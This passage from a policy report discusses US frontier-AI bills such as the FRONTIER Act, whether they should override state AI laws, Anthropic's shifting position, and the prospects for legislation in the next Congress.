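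Supporters reply that small firms are exempt. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that it covers only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This is a good answer to concerns about audits, because a firm that has to pay for one has already spent $1 billion, and 1.5 per cent more is unlikely to keep it out of the market. It is a less convincing answer to concerns about who writes the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the framework it examined would have the government develop its tests together with the companies being tested, which could let large companies shape the tests to fit their own methods. Exemptions also carry a risk, since a small developer can release a dangerous model too.

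Large companies probably have more to gain from the clauses that override state laws. They already do much of the testing that the bills require, but a single federal law would spare them from following several state ones. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the main targets of the FRONTIER Act's clause. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

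Anthropic's position on state laws seems to have shifted. In June it wrote that Congress should not override them unless the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Its October draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would allow a suspension only for imminent disasters. The draft probably doesn't meet the June condition, because the June framework included stronger ways to block a model.

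### Self-policing and the next Congress

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry, and Bloomberg wrote in October that his administration had rejected calls for more oversight. Yet officials in the same administration shut down Fable. Without a statute, the government could still block a model, but it would not have to publish a standard or meet a deadline.

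Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Gold reported on 10 September that only the Senate leaders' bill had a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft in early November.

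The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

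All the current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have.
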